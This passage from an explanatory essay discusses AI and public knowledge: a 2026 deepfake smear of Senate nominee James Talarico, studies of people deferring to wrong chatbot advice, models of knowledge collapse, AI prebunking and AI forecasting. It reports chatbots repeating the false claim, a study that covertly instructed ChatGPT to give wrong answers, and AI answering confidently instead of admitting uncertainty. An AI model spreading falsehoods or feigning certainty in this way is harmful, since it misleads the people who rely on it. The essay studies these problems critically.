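This makes X's demotion of news organisations look more serious than its promotion of activists. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether users of the ranked feed became less well informed.

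### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The speaker was probably generated by AI and appeared under a real man's name. In *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a report in a partisan newsletter, Shalev (2026) says someone had set up the account in September with the man's name and photograph. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up.

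The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Shalev gives a lower figure of more than 500,000 views by Wednesday, October 21. Neither figure measures how many viewers could vote in Texas.

Corrections came within about a day. On Wednesday, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real man said he was not the person in the video. The same day, Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had promoted a similar false claim in 2024 about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

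AI tools were slower to catch up. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when asked about it. Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries for search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Both companies had announced safeguards for the election in September.

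Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the failure to a "data void". When a rumour is new, reliable reporting on it may not exist yet, so a search tool finds mostly the rumour. She doubts that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting chatbots, but argues that the chatbots gave its claim the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible. She gives no figures for the audience, since NewsGuard tested what the tools would say and didn't count how many voters had asked them.

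None of these accounts reports a measured effect on voters. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters. Even if all 850,000 viewers had been registered there, under 5% of the state's electorate would have seen the video that day, and some of those viewers would have disbelieved it or already decided how to vote.

### Is the fear of AI misinformation overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They considered three ways generative AI might make misinformation worse.

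- **Quantity:** AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce, but the internet already held far more of them than people cared to read. A small minority, often with strong political views, consumes most of it.
- **Quality:** AI makes fakes more convincing, but propagandists could already edit photographs well. They often don't bother, because an old picture with a false caption works well enough.
- **Personalisation:** AI can tailor a message to each reader, but there is little evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive, and the message still has to reach its target.

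Simon's September 2026 essay concedes that chatbots persuade well but keeps the points about attention and personalisation.

The findings from Facebook support the argument about quantity. Exposure to misinformation was concentrated in a minority of users, and removing most of its known sources did not change beliefs. But removing three posts a day from an ordinary feed is a poor test of what would happen if AI filled the feed with falsehoods. Meta has also since ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States, so its defences against false posts there are now weaker.

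Most of the Talarico case fits the sceptics' account too. Storm-1516 had tried the same kind of smear two years earlier, and the video needed bots and an account with a large following before many people saw it. The chatbots' role fits less well, because Simon, Altay and Mercier were mainly concerned with AI as a way of making content, while in Texas AI tools also passed it on to people who had asked about it. Some of those people may have been trying to check the rumour. For about a day they wanted information and could find little reliable reporting, so the supply of true and false content could matter a great deal.

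Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* is more pessimistic. The fact-checking charity and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of false AI-generated or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times. They judged that 46 (41%) had a substantive potential to cause specific harms, such as financial loss, damage to health or social unrest.

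These ratings come from a model of what a false claim *could* do, and Full Fact didn't measure the content's actual effects. The researchers also chose the examples to illustrate possible effects, so the 41% doesn't describe AI fakes in general. The report does show that looking only at elections is too narrow a test of harm. A fake investment advertisement can ruin its victim without changing any votes, and a false rumour can start a riot if a few hundred people act on it. Simon, Altay and Mercier's points about average exposure don't rule out such harms, although a scam that empties someone's bank account doesn't necessarily make society worse at reasoning.

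The evidence on election results so far favours the sceptics, since Tadepalli found almost no visible effect of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms.

### When people stop believing true reports

Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that a flood of falsehoods could also make people distrust accurate sources. This could do more damage than gullibility, because most news is true. If 5 of every 100 reports are false, a reader who can't tell which and disbelieves 20 at random will reject, on average, 1 false report and 19 true ones.

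Politicians can exploit such doubt by calling a true report fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read a hypothetical response from the politician. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media.

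Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also found that removing most of the untrustworthy sources from people's feeds didn't change their trust in the media. Full Fact argues that every substantively misleading fake gives the public another reason to distrust information. This is reasonable, but the charity didn't test whether trust had fallen.

The result for video may not last, because it depends on people treating video as proof, and the experiments predate cheap, convincing AI video. Texans had already seen such a video from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. In March 2026, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described the committee's advertisement, in which an AI-generated Talarico spoke to the camera. A voter who had seen that advertisement and then the Russian fake would have had good reason to doubt the next damaging clip of any candidate,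 even if it was real.

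## Relying on AI to judge what is true

Many people who can't trust a video now ask an AI what happened. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed AI advice as a direct remedy for eroded epistemics, under the heading "ML for Improving Epistemics" (ML stands for machine learning). In 2023, Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that the public might come to depend entirely on fact-checking AI, even if it worked as intended.

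Under the proposal, an AI system could help political leaders by forecasting geopolitical events better than any human, raising considerations they have overlooked, and pointing out inconsistencies in their thinking. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate this research two out of three for importance, three for neglectedness, and two for tractability. They call it tentative because it might also make AI more capable in general. If this were hard to avoid, they would consider the work a less fruitful way to improve safety.

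*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly recommends building and testing AI tools for reasoning, deal-making and advice before AI greatly speeds up technological change. It cites Robert Kennedy's recollection that the United States would have taken a far riskier course in the Cuban Missile Crisis if forced to decide within 24 hours.

The warning and the proposal are compatible if leaders treat AI as one adviser among several while the public trusts its answers without question. But leaders may be no more careful than the public. Hendrycks and Mazeika elsewhere quote an engineering maxim that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable, which applies to a leader with an AI adviser.

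### What people do with wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use AI advice when some of it is wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

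In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to randomly selected puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could consult ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people choose the tempting wrong answer on their own. The 14-point drop in puzzles solved is a better measure of the harm.

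About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet its users still did better overall than people without it:

(71.0 + 31.5) / 2 = 51.3%, compared with 45.8%.

With AI, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. People without AI rated their confidence at 65% on average, about 20 points above their accuracy, while people with AI rated theirs at 77%, about 26 points above. Shaw and Nave found no significant drop in confidence among those given more wrong answers. They call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", though they add that deferring to a better system can be reasonable.

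By the same arithmetic, people would do better with an AI than without one until it got nearly two-thirds of such puzzles wrong, assuming they check an inaccurate chatbot as rarely as an accurate one. The experiment therefore supports a narrower worry than "surrender" suggests, which is that people catch few of an AI's mistakes and become more sure of themselves, even though they benefit from it on average.

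The second experiment added time pressure, which is closer to a leader's position in a crisis. Accurate AI made up for some of the accuracy lost to hurrying, while faulty AI still reduced accuracy. In the third, the researchers paid for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments show the phenomenon clearly but don't show how people use AI in everyday life, where they rarely get such prompt feedback.

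These experiments didn't measure whether people would decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that an AI was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

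In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. The researchers offered some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and let them decline for free, so they stood to gain by answering only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. Even so, those with AI declined just 2% of the questions and got 17% right. In another experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as summaries do in search engines, and people who weren't paid for accuracy declined only 1%.

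Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that, and their experience of chatbots may have given them good reason to expect a right answer. When the researchers tried three newer models, all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A chatbot that gives an answer when it should express uncertainty is partly at fault. On the first day of the Talarico video, an AI tool that reported the lack of reliable information would have served voters better than one that repeated the claim.

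### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

More accurate AI would reduce the harm in both sets of experiments. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different harm, which could get worse as AI advice improves. It comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements. Applied to medicine, the model works like this:

1. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular patient. In the model, knowing the patient is useless without the general knowledge.
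2. Studying a case produces both kinds of knowledge. The doctor learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know.
3. The doctor's reward comes from treating the patient well. One person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit that person, so the doctor ignores it when deciding how hard to study.
4. AI now gives accurate advice about the patient. Further study improves the treatment less than it used to, so the doctor studies less.
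5. Other doctors do the same, and the profession adds less to its general knowledge while some of what it knows goes out of date. Because knowledge of a patient is worth less when there is less general knowledge to apply to it, the next generation has even less reason to study.

In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next as follows:

1/K′ = 1/(K + nge) + d

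K is the current stock of general knowledge and K′ is the next generation's. Each person makes an effort e, each unit of effort adds g to that stock, and n people pool what they learn. The term d represents how much the world changes between generations. Since K measures precision, 1/K is the uncertainty that remains.

In an example with invented numbers, K is 10, the community's effort adds 10 and d is 0.05. Then 1/K′ is 1/20 + 0.05 = 0.1, so the stock stays at 10. If AI permanently halves everyone's effort, the stock falls to 8.6 in the next generation and eventually settles at about 7.8. It would collapse only if effort kept falling as the stock shrank.

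Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to a change in its reward. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. If the elasticity is lower, more accurate AI shrinks the stock of general knowledge but never eliminates it. If it is higher, general knowledge eventually disappears once AI accuracy passes a threshold, however much there was at the start. Even below that threshold, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses it all.

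Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate this elasticity for any real occupation. They suggest it is lower where institutions set a minimum level of effort, as medicine does by requiring years of training. Effort seems more likely to be that elastic among volunteers who answer strangers' questions online than among doctors, who must pass exams.

The basic model makes two other important assumptions, that knowledge of a case is worthless without general knowledge and that AI can't add to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. This exception is important in fields such as mathematics, where computers can check an AI's results. The main conclusion still holds if AI helps people pool what they know, provided this benefit doesn't grow too quickly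 as the AI's advice improves.

The people in the model behave rationally and the AI never misleads them. Better advice helps them up to a point, after which the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who deliberately makes the advice less precise. Such a policy would be hard to defend to a patient who needs the best available advice today.

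Better pooling of human knowledge is a more attractive remedy. If more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to shared knowledge, which gives people more reason to study. Pooling also raises the threshold of AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses. A collapse is still possible when effort is highly elastic, because the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. A very large community would have to grow to roughly the square of its size to withstand advice twice as precise.

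Some evidence supports the early steps. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Other research found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But some of the missing posts may have been routine questions that added nothing new, and neither finding shows that people know less. The process in the model is also closer to enfeeblement than to the flood of misinformation that Hendrycks and Mazeika feared.

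### AI against election rumours

AI can also help people resist falsehoods, as it did in the conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested prebunking, which warns people about a false claim before they encounter it. They ran the experiment with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election and published it in a journal in 2026.

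The researchers assigned each participant one of five election myths, such as the claim that hackers change the results. Some read an AI-written article that explained why the myth was false, while others read one about remote work. Everyone then read an article, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart, that promoted their assigned myth.

Participants rated their belief in the myth from 0 to 10. Average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among those who hadn't received a warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The warning mostly stopped people from becoming more convinced and did little to change what they already believed. The benefit was smaller a week later but still detectable.

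The warning had a weaker effect on trust in elections. Confidence in the national vote count fell in both groups after they read the Breitbart-based article, though it fell less among people who had read the warning. Linegar and colleagues could no longer detect this difference a week later.

Articles written entirely by AI countered election misinformation as well as those that people had reviewed. This matters because a rumour can spread faster than experts can write a reply. But Savat (2026) explains in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that experts had first refined the instructions used to generate the articles. They also supplied official information on election security and decided which claims were false. The AI had to write persuasively about facts that people had already established, which is much easier than judging a new rumour without any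 reliable reporting.

Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* reports that the team is now working with state officials on chatbots that answer voters' questions using their state's laws and procedures. This keeps the task narrow and gives officials a way to check the answers.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting has an advantage over fact-checking as a test of AI judgement, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety released a forecasting bot of the kind that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed. Critics objected that the answers to its test questions may have leaked. A bot tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training or found them online, in which case a high score doesn't show that it can predict anything.

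ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem because, as the research group Epoch AI explains, it asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

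Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Contests in which people and bots forecast at the same time are a better comparison.

These contests also show that AI has roughly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though the four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest on August 20, 2026. De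 Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

AI can now do much of the forecasting that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted, though they hoped for superhuman forecasts and AI only matches the best humans. Leaders also need to know what would happen if they imposed a blockade or signed a treaty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the questions on which AI still has to prove itself. They are harder to score, because a leader who imposes the blockade never learns what would have happened without it.

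### When everyone has the same adviser

An adviser that makes each person more accurate can still make a group less accurate. Suppose that 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all follow an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each person is more accurate, but the group's error rate rises from about 2% to 10% because everyone is now wrong on the same questions.

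A small group could benefit from following the AI. If five people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 68% of the time, which is less often than the AI. A leader with a few advisers may be in this position. An electorate or a scientific field is more like the larger group, but its members' errors are never fully independent, so it would lose less by following the AI than the example suggests.

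The larger group can also use the AI without copying it. If the 101 people each vote using their own judgement and the AI's answer counts as six extra votes, the group will be right about 99% of the time, as long as the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. This works only if people form their own view before seeing the AI's, which automatic search summaries make difficult.

Forecasters face a similar problem with market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price. A forecaster could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying it. If traders then relied on the copied forecasts, the price would contain less independent information and an early mistake could persist.

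Consulting several AI systems helps only if they are accurate enough and make different mistakes. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did. The weaker bots may have lowered the team's score, and bots built on the same few models may also have repeated each other's errors.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that well-calibrated AI could improve collective decisions, while poorly aligned AI could weaken people's skills and cause "epistemic drift". They propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. In the voting example, though, each person has little reason to keep judging without the AI, because following it raises their accuracy from 60% to 90%. The harm falls on the group, as it does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model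 when people stop adding to general knowledge.
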